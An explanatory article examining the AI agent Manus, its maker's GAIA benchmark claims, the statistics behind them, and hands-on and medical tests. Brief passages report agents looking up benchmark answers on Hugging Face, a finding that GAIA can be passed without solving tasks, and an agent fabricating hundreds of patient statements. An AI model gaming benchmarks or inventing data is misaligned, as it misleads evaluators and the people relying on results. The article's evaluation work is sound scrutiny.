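# Manus: its maker's performance claims and what independent tests found

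## What Manus is and what its maker claimed

Manus is an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps with little human input, using tools such as a browser and a code runner. A user types a request in ordinary language, such as to screen a batch of résumés or plan a trip, and Manus works for some minutes before delivering a report, a set of slides or a working website. Butterfly Effect, a startup that began in China and later moved to Singapore, launched it in March 2025. The company is often called Manus too. Xiao Hong founded and runs it, and its chief scientist, Yichao "Peak" Ji, presented the product at its launch. The company was then small for the field, with funding of more than $10 million, according to Chinese media reports cited by Fortune.

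### From a request to a finished product

Every agent of this type depends on a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, the model can only produce text, so software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. At each step, the model receives the request and a record of what has happened so far, then writes a next action, such as opening a web page. The scaffold performs the action and adds the result to the record. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or gets stuck.

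Butterfly Effect built a scaffold that divides the work between agents. According to Tizkova's *How Manus Uses E2B to Provide Agents With Virtual Computers*, a planner agent splits each request into a sequence of subtasks, which executor agents then carry out. The agent has 27 tools, according to co-founder Tao Zhang, and can use them to visit and scroll through pages in the Chromium browser, run commands in a terminal, and create, edit or delete files. Tizkova works for E2B, which supplies the virtual computers, and the piece is marketing, but outside users described much the same sequence. Yong Qian, the founder of OmniEdge, told Fortune that Manus writes a task list, performs the steps one by one, fixes problems and asks the user when it needs new instructions. A researcher writing for UNU, the United Nations University, watched a to-do list update while Manus searched research papers,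 developer forums and news articles, then went for a coffee and found a detailed report about fifteen minutes later.

For each task, Manus starts a virtual machine, which is a computer that exists as software on a server, with its own files, browser and network connection. The company calls this a sandbox. In a January 2026 post, Manus said the agent has unrestricted control of the sandbox and can even format its disk, because operations inside one sandbox cannot damage another task or the company's own service. The agent can still affect outside websites, for example by submitting a form. Tasks can run side by side, and they continue when the user's laptop is shut. An idle sandbox goes to sleep, and the company may recycle it after 7 days for free users or 21 days for Pro subscribers. If the user returns after that, Manus restores the finished files but not the intermediate code.

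Before choosing a whole computer, the team tried Docker, a common way of running programs in lightweight containers. According to Tizkova, they gave it up because a container took 10 to 20 seconds to start, compared with about 150 milliseconds for an E2B machine, and lacked the full operating system functions that the agent needs to install software for itself. The product's name comes from the Latin *mens et manus*, "mind and hand", the motto of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The company describes the language model as the mind and the sandbox as the most powerful of the hands.

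Users can watch the agent work on the remote machine, and step in, through a window called "Manus's Computer". In heise online's *The Chinese AI agent Manus brings web search, Ubuntu sandbox*, the tester could also open the code in Visual Studio Code, a programming editor, though the editor allowed little interaction. If a website requires a password or a test that the visitor is human, Manus pauses and waits for the user. The company used the word "autonomous" heavily, but Manus runs by itself only between such pauses, and the number of pauses depends on the task.

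### The models underneath

Butterfly Effect built Manus on other companies' models rather than training its own base model. On the Monday after the launch, Ji confirmed on X that Manus ran on Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and on fine-tuned versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, and it costs far less than building a model from scratch. Fortune put the cost of building the most advanced systems at tens of millions of dollars. It was unclear at the time how much the startup had added to the models.

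In a talk that ZenML summarized, a speaker from Manus said the company had spent $1 million on Claude, its main model, in the first 14 days, or about $71,000 a day. Manus also took part of its scaffold from an open-source project called Browser Use. The team used the project's communication layer to connect the model to a browser, but left out its agent framework.

Manus still relies on other companies' models, now from more suppliers. According to the company's posts of September and October 2026, collected in Releasebot's *Manus Release Notes* (2026), Manus picks a model for each part of a task and can deploy hundreds of sub-agents at once, and the Manus Flex option lets customers use a model from a provider they already pay. "Manus" has therefore never referred to one fixed system. A score from March 2025 applies to the scaffold and models used at that time, and a later score may be higher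 because Butterfly Effect improved its software, because Anthropic or another supplier improved a model, or both. Manus' anniversary letter, *AI shouldn't just think, it should also do*, thanked other AI developers and said that the year's progress in foundation models had made the company's own work possible.

### The launch of March 2025

The public first saw Manus in a demonstration video released on March 5, 2025. According to the anniversary letter, the video cost $24.80 to make, which covered a subscription to an editing tool and the rights to the music. It showed Manus screening résumés, researching property and analyzing stocks, each from a simple prompt. Laptop Mag's *What is Manus AI?* described how, for the stock analysis, the agent fetched data through APIs (the channels by which one program requests data from another) and then published its analysis as a website with interactive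 charts. The video spread quickly. It was good evidence that Manus could do such things at least once, but the company had chosen the examples, so viewers could not tell from them how often the same request would fail.

The company presented Manus as the world's "first general AI agent". Ji called it "a truly autonomous agent" and said, as quoted by KrASIA, "While other AI stops at generating ideas, Manus delivers results." These phrases are hard to test. OpenAI, Anthropic and others had already released agents that could browse the web, do research and complete multi-step tasks on a user's computer, so the claim to be first depends on the word "general", and there is no agreed point at which an agent becomes general.

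The company gave figures for one claim, that Manus had set a new best result at all three difficulty levels of GAIA and had beaten OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, then a month old, at every level (Johnivan, 2025, *Is the New Manus AI Agent Better Than OpenAI’s?*). GAIA is a 2023 benchmark of 466 questions for AI assistants, each with one short correct answer.

Few people could check the claims, because Manus opened as an invitation-only preview with no date for general release. KrASIA wrote that invitation codes were reportedly selling for thousands of dollars. ChinaTalk's *Manus* cited reports of second-hand listings at 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $14,000) but doubted that anybody had paid that much. Asking prices are weak evidence of demand and no evidence of quality, since most people who wanted a code had not used the product. Early users gave mixed reports.

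Commentators compared Manus to DeepSeek, the Chinese startup that had unsettled Silicon Valley in January 2025 with a competitive model that it said had cost a fraction of what American rivals spent. Both came from little-known Chinese companies that appeared to have caught up with American ones, which raised the question of how large the American lead was. The comparison was otherwise poor, because DeepSeek had trained its own model and published detailed papers, whereas Butterfly Effect had built a product on other companies' models and released no technical paper, code or weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) with it. Outside researchers therefore couldn't inspect Manus or run it themselves. They had only the video, the company's GAIA scores and, in some cases, an invitation. In July 2025, four months after the launch, the company published a post on engineering lessons from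 building Manus.

### What happened to the company

In December 2025, eight months after launching, Manus announced $100 million in annual recurring revenue, which is subscription income projected over a year (Fortune, 2025). Later that month Meta agreed to buy the company, for more than $2 billion according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Siegler (2025) in *Manus*. In April 2026 the Chinese government's foreign investment review office prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it, according to 吕 (2026) in *Manus 2.0独立回归，直面大厂Agent竞争*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Manus announced on September 1 that it was independent again under its founding team, and released Manus 2.0 on September 28. On October 8 its parent company, Butterfly Effect, announced a funding round of more than $500 million, led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, without disclosing a valuation,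 according to TechNode's *Manus parent Butterfly Effect completes more than $500 million funding round* (2026).

### The figures for Manus 2.0

Manus 2.0 introduced Cascade, a new version of the scaffold, which the company calls a harness. Cascade starts each project with few capabilities loaded and adds specialized ones as needed. The reasoning is that a model is slower and costs more to run if it has to read the instructions for every possible tool at every step. In the launch post, which Releasebot reproduces, the company reported that Cascade "in one tested configuration" used 23.2% fewer tokens than its previous system, finished tasks in 28.2% less time and cost 32% less to run. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and suppliers charge by the token.

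By these figures, a task that used to take ten minutes and cost a dollar would now take a little over seven minutes and cost 68 cents. Cost fell more than token use, so each token cost about 11% less. The company may have moved some of the work to cheaper models or saved on machine time.

The percentages compare two versions of Manus, so they don't show whether either is faster or cheaper than a rival agent. They also come from a single setup, and 吕 noted that the company stressed this and did not present them as an average across its service. The post introduces them with the words "Better results. Less waste.", but all three numbers measure waste, not the quality of the work. *Manus 2.0突然发布！挑战Meta Muse* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, nevertheless took them as a sign that task results had improved too. That does not follow, because an agent can save tokens by checking its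 work less as well as by working more efficiently.

Manus had compared itself with its own past performance before. When it released version 1.5 in October 2025, it said the average task took just under 4 minutes, down from 15 minutes in April, a reduction large enough for users to notice. It also said output quality had improved by 15% in internal tests, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The 15% figure is hard to interpret unless the company also says what it scored and how.

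Manus does not appear to have prominently announced any newer scores on a public benchmark. Manus (2026) lists more than a hundred posts on the company's website from June 2025 to November 2026, and no title mentions a result on GAIA or any other public test, though a post could contain a score that its title doesn't mention. Most of the titles are about new features, connections to other companies' software and satisfied customers. Manus also published its own rankings of AI products, including "10 Best AI Agents in 2026, Reviewed and Compared", but it is not an independent judge of its own market. For a measured comparison with a named rival on a test that others can also run, the company still relies on its GAIA scores from March 2025.

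## How much the GAIA scores show

GAIA is a benchmark of questions that a person with a web browser can usually answer in 6 to 17 minutes, but that the AI systems of 2023 mostly got wrong. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues introduced it in *GAIA* (2023). The team came from Meta, Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models and datasets) and AutoGPT (an early open-source agent project). Models were already doing well on professional exams in subjects such as law, and the team thought ever harder exams were the wrong way to test a general assistant. They chose tasks that are simple to understand but take several steps to carry out.

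### What a question looks like

One of the hardest GAIA questions starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for January 21, 2006, which shows two astronauts, one of whom looks much smaller than the other. The task is to find which member of the smaller astronaut's NASA group had spent the least time in space by August 2023, excluding those who never flew, and how many minutes that person had spent there.

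An agent has to find the picture, work out who the smaller astronaut is, look up that astronaut's group, list its members, find each member's total time in space, exclude those with none, pick the smallest total and convert it to minutes. The answer is White, with 5,876 minutes, or just under 98 hours. No step is hard, but a mistake at almost any of them makes the answer wrong. An agent that gets each of the eight steps right 95% of the time, and never catches its own mistakes, would answer such a question correctly about 66% of the time.

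The questions come in three levels. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and five steps. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools, and Level 3 has no upper limit on either. The team set the levels by counting the steps and tools its question writers used, so the levels measure difficulty for people and only roughly for machines.

A program compares the agent's final answer with the reference answer and gives a point only for a match. It allows small differences in format, which is necessary because the astronaut question asks for a comma in the thousands, while the reference answer in the paper, "White; 5876", has none. To check that each question had only one right answer, two more people answered it independently of its writer. About 68% of the questions passed unchanged, and the team corrected or removed the rest.

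In the 2023 tests, people answered 92% of the questions correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools) answered 15%. Even with these tools, GPT-4 scored no more than 30% at Level 1 and solved nothing at Level 3. The researchers chose the plugins by hand to suit each question, so the 15% score is, if anything, too high.

GAIA tests only part of what Butterfly Effect was selling. It scores only an agent's final answer, and no question requires the agent to do more on a website than click, so it doesn't test uploads, posts or bookings. A high score is good evidence that an agent can find and combine facts, but much weaker evidence that it can write a useful report or build a working website, the kind of finished product Butterfly Effect promised.

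### What Manus reported, and what it left out

In a chart published at launch, Manus's maker reported GAIA scores of 86.5% at Level 1, 70.1% at Level 2 and 57.7% at Level 3. It listed OpenAI's Deep Research at 74.3%, 69.1% and 47.6%, figures it took from OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). It labelled both sets "pass@1", the share of questions an agent answers correctly on a single attempt.

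Manus (2025) said in a footnote on its launch page that it had tested the agent in standard mode, with the same setup that users got. This counts in the company's favor, because it could have tried for a higher score by using the slower, high-effort mode that Fortune reported.

The company did not say on the launch page which questions it had used, how many times it had run them, or whether it had submitted the results to GAIA's official leaderboard. The choice of questions matters because GAIA's authors published the answers to about a third of them, the validation set, and withheld the other 300 or so for the leaderboard. (The 2023 paper counts 166 public questions, later users 165.)

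Manus probably used the validation set. Most teams did, and *Agent KB* (2025) gives the usual reason, that earlier results were on those questions and a new system has to use them too to be comparable. OpenAI almost certainly used them as well. Weighting Deep Research's three scores by the number of validation questions at each level (53 at Level 1, 86 at Level 2 and 26 at Level 3) gives exactly the 67.36% average that OpenAI published.

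Manus's scores only partly fit the standard set of 165 questions. The Level 3 score of 57.7% matches 15 right answers out of 26. But the Level 1 score of 86.5% cannot come from a single run on the standard 53 questions, because 45 right answers give 84.9% and 46 give 86.8%. The Level 2 score of 70.1% is likewise impossible in a single run on the standard 86 questions. The company may have averaged several runs. Or it may have counted one Level 1 question as Level 2, since 45 out of 52 is 86.5% and 61 out of 87 is 70.1%.

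Manus also appears never to have submitted to the GAIA leaderboard, though the evidence is thin. In *Manus got a high socre on GAIA but not in the leaderboard?*, a thread on the leaderboard's discussion page, the user spongebobb asked why the agent was missing, and one reply suggested that the company had reported only validation results. More than a year after the launch, Steel.dev, a site that collects agent scores, still marked the Manus entry as self-reported but described most of the entries above it as official submissions.

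Results on the public questions deserve some suspicion, whoever reports them. OpenAI found the answers "widely leaked online" and blocked several websites to keep Deep Research from reading them there. Manus mentioned no such precaution on its launch page, though it may have taken one. Developers can also tune an agent to the public questions, even unintentionally, because they practise on them. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a report by a team at the Chinese retailer JD.com, gives both scores for its agent: 75.2% on the public questions and 67.1% on the withheld ones. The same drop would put Manus at about 65% on the withheld questions, but one agent's drop doesn't reliably predict another's.

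Future AGI's *Manus AI Benchmark Results, Pricing and Best Alternatives in 2026* reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley showed in April 2026 that an agent can get a high GAIA score without solving the tasks. This is not evidence that Manus did so.

### How large the lead was

*Agent KB* and *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) both give the validation set's split as 53, 86 and 26 questions. If Manus used that set, its percentages represent small numbers of questions.

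| Level | Questions | Manus, one attempt | Deep Research, one attempt | Manus's lead in questions | Deep Research, most consistent of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 86.5% | 74.3% | 6.5 | 78.7% |
| 2 | 86 | 70.1% | 69.1% | 0.9 | 73.2% |
| 3 | 26 | 57.7% | 47.6% | 2.6 | 58.0% |
| All | 165 | 73.4% | 67.4% | 10.0 | 72.6% |

Manus's average of 73.4% is a calculation from its three scores, because the company's chart had no overall figure.

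Manus's lead of ten questions in 165 could be real, but it could also be partly luck. The standard error is roughly how much a score would typically change if GAIA had used a different set of questions of the same kind. For a score p on n questions, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. At Level 3 that is √(0.577 × 0.423 / 26), or 9.7 percentage points, and Manus led by 10.1 points. At Level 1 the standard error is 4.7 points and the lead was 12.2, which is firmer. At Level 2 the standard error is 4.9 points and the lead was one point, so the two agents were effectively tied.

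These figures cover only the uncertainty in Manus's score, and Deep Research's score has its own. But if both agents faced the same questions, an unusually easy set would have raised both scores. The proper test therefore compares the agents question by question. That requires each agent's answer to every question, which neither company gave in its launch post. *Agent Behavior as Code* reports such a comparison, with a gap of about the same size. Two agents scored 57.7% and 46.2% on the 26 Level 3 questions, a difference of three questions. McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one agent got right and the other got wrong, gave a p-value of 0.453. This means that two equally good agents would split those questions at least that unevenly about 45% of the time.

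Errors in the benchmark also matter at this scale. Users of the dataset on Hugging Face have reported that several reference answers in the public set are wrong, and one wrong reference answer at Level 3 can change that level's score by 3.8 points.

The scores in the last column of the table aren't directly comparable. Manus got 73.4% with one attempt at each question, while OpenAI got 72.6% by having Deep Research attempt each question 64 times and taking the most consistent answer. This method takes about 64 times as much computing, but it removes many one-off errors, because right answers agree with each other and wrong ones often don't. The two scores therefore don't show that the agents were equally good, or that Manus was far better. Manus might also have scored higher with this method, but nobody published that result.

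Allowing an agent only one attempt does not limit how much work it does, because it can search for a long time, check its result and start again before it commits to an answer. Manus did not publish its cost per question with its scores, so its lead may have come partly from spending more on each question.

Manus's claim to a new best result at all three levels was correct only for single attempts. Its chart left out a row of OpenAI's table in which Deep Research, with 64 answers, scored 73.2% on Level 2 and 58.0% on Level 3, both higher than Manus's scores.

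### Independent runs at Princeton

The best outside evidence on GAIA comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a team at Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a testing system the team built so that they could run agents themselves instead of collecting scores from developers. It gives each agent the same tasks, runs many of them in parallel on virtual machines, and records every language model call and its cost. The team made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. They also used a language model to search the logs from four benchmarks, not including GAIA, for shortcuts, and found agents looking up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face.

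For GAIA, the team uses the 165 public questions. In Princeton University's 2025 *GAIA Benchmark* results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet High, a February 2025 model set to reason at length, scored 64.2% with HAL's own general-purpose scaffold. The run cost $122.49, or about 74 cents a question. Claude Opus 4 High answered one more question correctly, scoring 64.8%, and its run cost $665.89.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet High got 57.7% at Level 3, the same as Manus. Overall it scored about nine points lower than Manus, mostly because of Level 1, where it got 67.9%. A scaffold can easily make a difference of that size. Princeton University's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* page lists that model at 74.5% with HAL's scaffold, for $178.20, and at 30.9% with Open Deep Research, a Hugging Face scaffold, for $451.84. So a company could build a much better agent than its rivals from a model anyone can rent, as Butterfly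 Effect said it had done.

Other developers' results also make Manus's score more believable. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* lists an open-source agent, MiroFlow, at 74.5%, and a closed one, Langfun, at 71.5%, both built mainly on Claude 3.7. These scores don't come from HAL, and some of the same doubts apply to them. They suggest that a good team could score in the low seventies with the models of early 2025, and that Manus's lead didn't last long.

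The best GAIA score on the main leaderboard of Princeton University's *HAL* is still Claude Sonnet 4.5's 74.5%. The team has paused adding new models there and now focuses on reliability, for example whether an agent gives the same answer when it repeats a task. In the team's newer reliability results, *Benchmark*, the most accurate agent scores 79.2% on GAIA but ranks third for reliability. The most reliable agent scores 68.5%.

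Manus does not appear in HAL's GAIA table, and no other outside group seems to have rerun it on the benchmark. *Assessing Manus*, by the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, reproduces the launch chart with a note that a third party still needed to validate the scores. Validating them would have been difficult during the invitation-only preview. The company now offers an interface that lets other programs give Manus tasks, so an evaluator could run all 165 questions on the current version, but could no longer test the March 2025 version.

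### The same scores in 2026

Writers kept using the launch figures long after the product had changed. *Manus AI Agent Review* (Bhan, 2026) repeated the Level 1 and Level 3 scores in March 2026, while naming version 1.5 as the stable release. Kanerika, a technology firm, wrote on its blog that Manus 1.5 "still reports" roughly 86.5% at Level 1, implying that the newer version had been tested. In October 2026, Future AGI, which sells tools for evaluating agents, put the scores in the Manus 2.0 row of a comparison table. It labeled them as self-reported launch results and confirmed that posts by Manus's maker on later versions contain no new GAIA runs.

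Steel.dev made a different mistake in its ranking, last updated in April 2026. It lists Manus's score on the easiest level alone, 86.5%, against Deep Research's average over all three levels, 67.36%. Manus therefore appears to lead by 19 points, but a like-for-like comparison gives six.

Rivals also use Manus's old score for comparison. *Tendem* (2026), a paper on a service that combines AI with human workers, listed Manus at 73.4% and its own agent at 78.2%, but warned that the other systems' figures came from their vendors and that the setups might differ. Dupple's *How Leni beat Genspark and Manus on the GAIA benchmark in 2026* said that the agent Leni had taken "first place globally" by correctly answering 128 of the 165 public questions, about seven more than Manus.

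By then GAIA's organizers had closed their leaderboard for the public questions because it was "no longer informative". On the withheld questions, GAIA lists a June 2026 entry from CustomGPT.ai, a system that combines several models, at 93.4% overall and 87.8% at Level 3.

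## What hands-on testers found

Most tasks people give an agent, unlike GAIA's questions, have no short answer that a program can mark. The early evidence on such tasks comes from people who got an invitation, gave Manus their own assignments and judged the results themselves. The most detailed account appeared in MIT Technology Review in March 2025. Caiwei Chen, who covers Chinese technology for the magazine, gave Manus three assignments and compared the results with Deep Research's.

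### Three assignments for MIT Technology Review

Chen first asked for a list of reporters who cover technology in China. Manus returned five names, with examples of notable work for only some of them. When she asked why, Manus gave time constraints as one reason. Its explanation is weak evidence of the actual cause, because a language model explains its behavior the way it writes everything else, by producing plausible text. After Chen objected to the thin list, Manus produced one with 30 names. The exchange took a little over an hour.

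The agent's mistake was to stop at five reporters. It could evidently find 30, since it did so with the same tools once she pushed. An agent with an open-ended task has to judge for itself when the work is finished. GAIA hardly tests this, because each question has a single answer and the work ends when the agent finds it.

Her second assignment was an apartment search in New York. She asked for some kind of outdoor space, which Manus interpreted too literally, excluding every apartment without a private terrace or balcony. After she explained what she meant, it produced a broader and more useful list. The search took less than half an hour, including the corrections. Property listings suit an agent well because they are public and present details such as price and location in a regular format.

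For the third and much larger assignment, Chen asked Manus for 50 candidates for Innovators Under 35, a yearly list published by MIT Technology Review. After three hours, Manus had full profiles of three people. At that rate, 50 would have taken about two days. She pressed for the complete list and got one, but it overrepresented certain universities and fields. She gave up after a warning that Manus might perform worse if she kept adding text.

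Chen judged Manus's results better than Deep Research's on two of the three tasks, but found it slower and more prone to failure. Her account suggests that Manus did well when the task was narrow and the information was openly available, and badly when it had to search worldwide for people who met several conditions at once. Her corrections also mattered, because she knows the reporters on her own beat and could see at once that five names were too few. Someone new to the subject might have accepted the list.

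### Praise, complaints and a train ticket

Other early users disagreed about Manus, though less about its speed. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, praised its "great quality outcomes" in comments reported by Fortune, but noted that it took longer than Deep Research. Ashutosh Shrivastava, a software developer in Bangalore, used it to build a website and a game. He said he had tried hundreds of AI tools and had seen nothing like it. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, called it "a half-finished product" and suspected that the startup had released it early to attract investors. These accounts don't include the users' requests or the results, so a reader can't tell whether Yiran Chen was stricter than Unutmaz or asked for something harder.

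Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, gave more detail in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He had not received an invitation but managed to use Manus for two tasks. He found that it did better than two American products that operate a computer for the user, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Computer Use. Operator had repeatedly struggled to book a trip on the website of Amtrak, the American passenger railway, but Manus reached the payment step on its first try. Ball stopped there because he didn't trust Manus's maker with his card details.

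He also watched Manus lose track of what it was doing on one task and fall into an endless loop on another. He called it the best general agent of this type he had used, but said he had never used a good one. For research, he would still pick Deep Research "any day".

That last judgment seems to contradict Caiwei Chen's, but the two reviewers judged somewhat different things. Chen compared results on three assignments, two of which mostly involved collecting names or listings that met a set of conditions. Ball stated a general preference, based partly on his view that the models inside Manus were weaker than o3, the OpenAI model behind Deep Research. A weaker model with a full browser may well be better than a stronger one at gathering listings and worse at analyzing a hard subject. Chen's comparison is the better evidence for tasks like hers, since she reports how each one went.

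United Nations University's *Beyond Chatbots* describes a test closer to ordinary desk research. The tester asked for a critical analysis of Llama 4, a family of models that Meta had just released, including whether its published test results could be trusted. The first report had no citations. Manus added numbered references when asked, and working links when asked again. When the tester had asked Manus before the test what it could do, it listed writing articles "with proper citations" among its abilities.

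The report also leaned toward criticism of Llama 4, partly because the request had asked for a critical analysis and for concerns. More seriously, Manus repeated claims from Reddit users who said they had inside knowledge that Meta had manipulated benchmark results, without making clear that the claims were unverified. The tester knew enough to notice this. The request also asked how to get access to "Mammoth", but the Llama 4 model released alongside Scout is called Maverick. This could have been a useful small test, since a good human researcher would have pointed out the error, but the account doesn't mention whether Manus did.

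Future of Being Human's *Can agentic AI build your entire online course?* describes two tests of Manus at Arizona State University. In one, Manus created an online course, with "some glitches". In the other, it designed, conducted and wrote up a study of human subjects without any humans. The second is a strange way to judge an agent, because such a study can only contain simulated responses, and even a perfect write-up would tell us nothing about how people behave. It can show that Manus is able to produce something with the form of a research paper. The user had asked for the invented data, so they aren't a fault of the agent, but they do show that a professional appearance is little evidence that the contents are true.

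### Overloaded servers or a flawed agent

Far more people wanted to use Manus than the company could serve, so some of the failures may have been due to limited capacity. A rough test for identifying these is whether more servers would have prevented them.

More computing capacity would have prevented most of the refused and stalled tasks. Caiwei Chen several times saw a notice that the service was too busy to start a new task, and sometimes the agent's computer froze on one page for a long time. Fortune reported complaints that Manus was slow and sometimes crashed before finishing, and said the likely cause was limited computing resources. The company reported that average task time fell between April and October 2025, which fits this explanation, but it also changed its software during that period, so extra servers may not account for all of the improvement.

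Server problems did not cause every crash. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of an agent's work grows with every page it opens. On a long task, the scaffold has to shorten the record or drop parts of it, and may drop something the agent needs. The warning Caiwei Chen received about adding too much text suggests this kind of limit, which more servers would not remove.

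An agent can get stuck in an endless loop when an action fails and the record doesn't clearly show the failure. The situation then looks much the same as before, so the model is likely to choose the same action again. Developers can reduce the problem by capping the number of steps or by having the scaffold detect repetition, but both have drawbacks. For example, a cap that stops a loop will also stop a long task that was going well. Ball called losing track and looping "extremely common agent problems" and guessed that the models, the scaffold and scarce computing had all contributed to what he saw. Scarce computing could at most have contributed indirectly to a loop, for instance if pages loaded so slowly that actions appeared to fail.

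Some problems came from websites blocking Manus, rather than from its servers or model. In Chen's first task, Manus ran into paywalls and tests meant to keep out automated visitors. She could take over the browser and complete some of the tests herself, but many news sites still blocked the agent because its activity looked suspicious. Better models don't solve this, because publishers may want to keep out even competent agents, and an agent that got past the barriers by itself would raise other problems. Users can easily miss that the agent bases its answer only on the pages it could open. This may partly explain the unbalanced list of innovators, since Manus also had trouble reaching academic papers and paid news articles during that search.

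Factual errors are faults in the agent itself. Some early users told Fortune they had found mistakes. The Llama 4 report had a related fault, as it included unverified claims from Reddit, a weak source that the model treated as a strong one. More servers would help only if the company used them to have the agent check its work, for example by looking for a second source for each claim.

Outright fabrication is harder to measure from accounts like these, and the most precise numbers that might seem to apply to Manus are for OpenManus, a separate open-source agent. Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) tested OpenManus, running on Llama 4, in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*. In 214 simulated consultations, it made up 728 patient statements or measurement results, about 3.4 per case. A filter caught 532 of them. OpenManus shares part of its name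 and a general approach with Manus, but not its models or code, so these counts can't be attributed to Manus. The study does illustrate why agents are vulnerable to fabrication. An agent calls its model many times, any call can introduce an invention, and later steps may treat that invention as fact once it is in the record.

In a brief reply for the company, Ji told MIT Technology Review that the team was working on the failure rate. Ji thereby conceded that the rate was too high, but didn't say how much of it came from overload and how much from the agent. Only the company had the logs that could have shown this.

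### How far a handful of tasks can go

Hands-on tests have one clear advantage over GAIA because the tasks are real and the person judging the result actually wanted it. But they are weak measurements. Caiwei Chen preferred Manus on two tasks out of three. If Manus and Deep Research were equally good, so that each task was a coin toss, Manus would still win at least two of the three half the time. Ball's two wins out of two would happen a quarter of the time. Both testers may well have been right, but their descriptions of what happened are much more useful than their tallies.

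Failure rates are even harder to estimate this way. An agent that failed one task in five would get through three tasks without a failure about half the time, so one tester could call it reliable while another called the same product half-finished. None of these testers reports running the same request several times, which is the simplest way to find out how much of a result was luck.

The testers weren't a random sample of users either. According to Ball, the company seemed to favor high-profile influencers in giving out access. People who wait nearly a month for an invitation, as the United Nations University tester did, are probably more interested in such tools than most people, and more forgiving of them. The testers also knew which product had produced each result, so the excitement around the launch could have biased their judgment in either direction.

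Most of the good results depended on a person's corrections. The reporter list, the apartment search and the Llama 4 citations all improved because someone noticed a fault and asked Manus to fix it. This is a good way to use a tool, and Chen liked it, but it tests an agent with a capable supervisor. The company had promised a "truly autonomous" agent, and that promise should be judged by the results Manus produced before anyone stepped in, which were a list of five names, a search that excluded good apartments, and a report without sources.

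The early testers had agreed to try an unfinished preview of Manus. Their reports are good evidence about the product in the spring of 2025, but weaker evidence about any later version.

### Two medical tests

Two peer-reviewed studies published in early 2026 avoid some of these weaknesses because they tested Manus on many more questions and scored its answers against a key. Both are about medicine, and their results look very different.

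For *Accuracy and reliability of Manus, ChatGPT, and Claude in case-based dental diagnosis* (2026), Madfa, Alshammari and colleagues wrote 117 four-option multiple-choice questions based on dental cases and had four dental consultants agree on the right answers. They put every question to Manus, ChatGPT and Claude twice, ten days apart. Manus got 106 right the first time (90.6%) and 108 the second (92.3%). Claude got 107 and 108, and ChatGPT got 87 and 90.

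In the repeat test, only four of Manus's answers changed between right and wrong, with three improving and one getting worse. It got eight questions wrong both times. So Manus was consistent on short, self-contained questions, unlike in the early reviews, where it crashed and got stuck in loops. But multiple-choice questions give an agent few chances to go wrong, because it doesn't have to decide when to stop and may not need to open any websites.

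The paper reports that Manus's lead over ChatGPT was not statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.273. Its own counts point the other way. In the comparison of the two, Manus alone was right on 23 questions and ChatGPT alone on two. McNemar's test, applied to those counts, puts the chance of so uneven a split between equally good systems at about 1 in 50,000. (The counts give ChatGPT 87 right answers, where the second-round total is 90, but three questions are too few to change the conclusion.)

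Manus's lead over ChatGPT is real, but it is weak evidence for Manus because the ChatGPT model was GPT-4 Turbo, in a version from January 2024. Madfa and colleagues also tested Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, and it did just as well as Manus, even though it is older than the Claude models Manus was built on. Manus's agent features added no measurable benefit here, though scores above 90% left little room for improvement.

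Liu and colleagues used much harder questions. They took 862 multiple-choice questions from MedAgentsBench, a medical benchmark, each answered correctly by fewer than half of a panel of language models. They also used the biology and medicine questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which experts designed to be extremely difficult.

| System | MedAgentsBench, 862 hard questions | Humanity's Last Exam, 222 text questions | Humanity's Last Exam, 58 questions with images |
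|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 16.1% | 7.7% | 5.2% |
| OpenManus | 30.3% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.8% | 5.9% | 10.3% |
| Llama 4 | 23.2% | 5.0% | 10.3% |

The differences on Humanity's Last Exam are too small to mean anything. On the image questions, Manus got three right (5.2%) and GPT-4.1, a language model without tools, got six (10.3%). The gap on MedAgentsBench is real. Manus got about 139 questions right and GPT-4.1 about 248, and their margins of error are far from overlapping.

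This is the worst independent result for Manus, and it is hard to explain. A scaffold can help with these questions, since OpenManus scored seven points more than Llama 4, the model it runs on. Manus may have used a model that was weak on this material, or stopped its research too early, as it did with the list of reporters. Liu and colleagues couldn't find out why, because Manus is closed and they couldn't see its internal reasoning. For the same reason, they had to leave it out of their simulated consultations, where the system questions a patient step by step before making a diagnosis. Those would have been a better test of an agent than multiple choice.

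The gap between 92% and 16% comes mostly from how the questions were chosen. One set covers standard dental practice, and the other contains only questions that most models had already failed. Neither score measures Manus's general ability, and neither study can show whether the faults from its first weeks persist. Both studies were published in 2026, but the dental study used the March 2025 version of Manus, and the models that Liu and colleagues compared with it date from the same spring. Manus did not have to book, build or compile anything in either study, so it had little chance to get stuck in a loop or run into a blocked website.

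### No outside test of Manus 2.0 yet

No independent test of Manus 2.0 seems to have appeared by early December 2026, a little over two months after its release. Version 2.0 would need a different kind of test from the early ones, because the company now wants its agents to do more without a person watching. 吕 describes a feature, Automations, that lets an incoming email, a calendar event or a message in the workplace app Slack start a task. Constantin (2026) reports in *Manus 2.0 and Cue give AI agents their own email, phone* that the company also launched Cue with version 2.0, an app that gives each agent its own email address, phone number and wallet.

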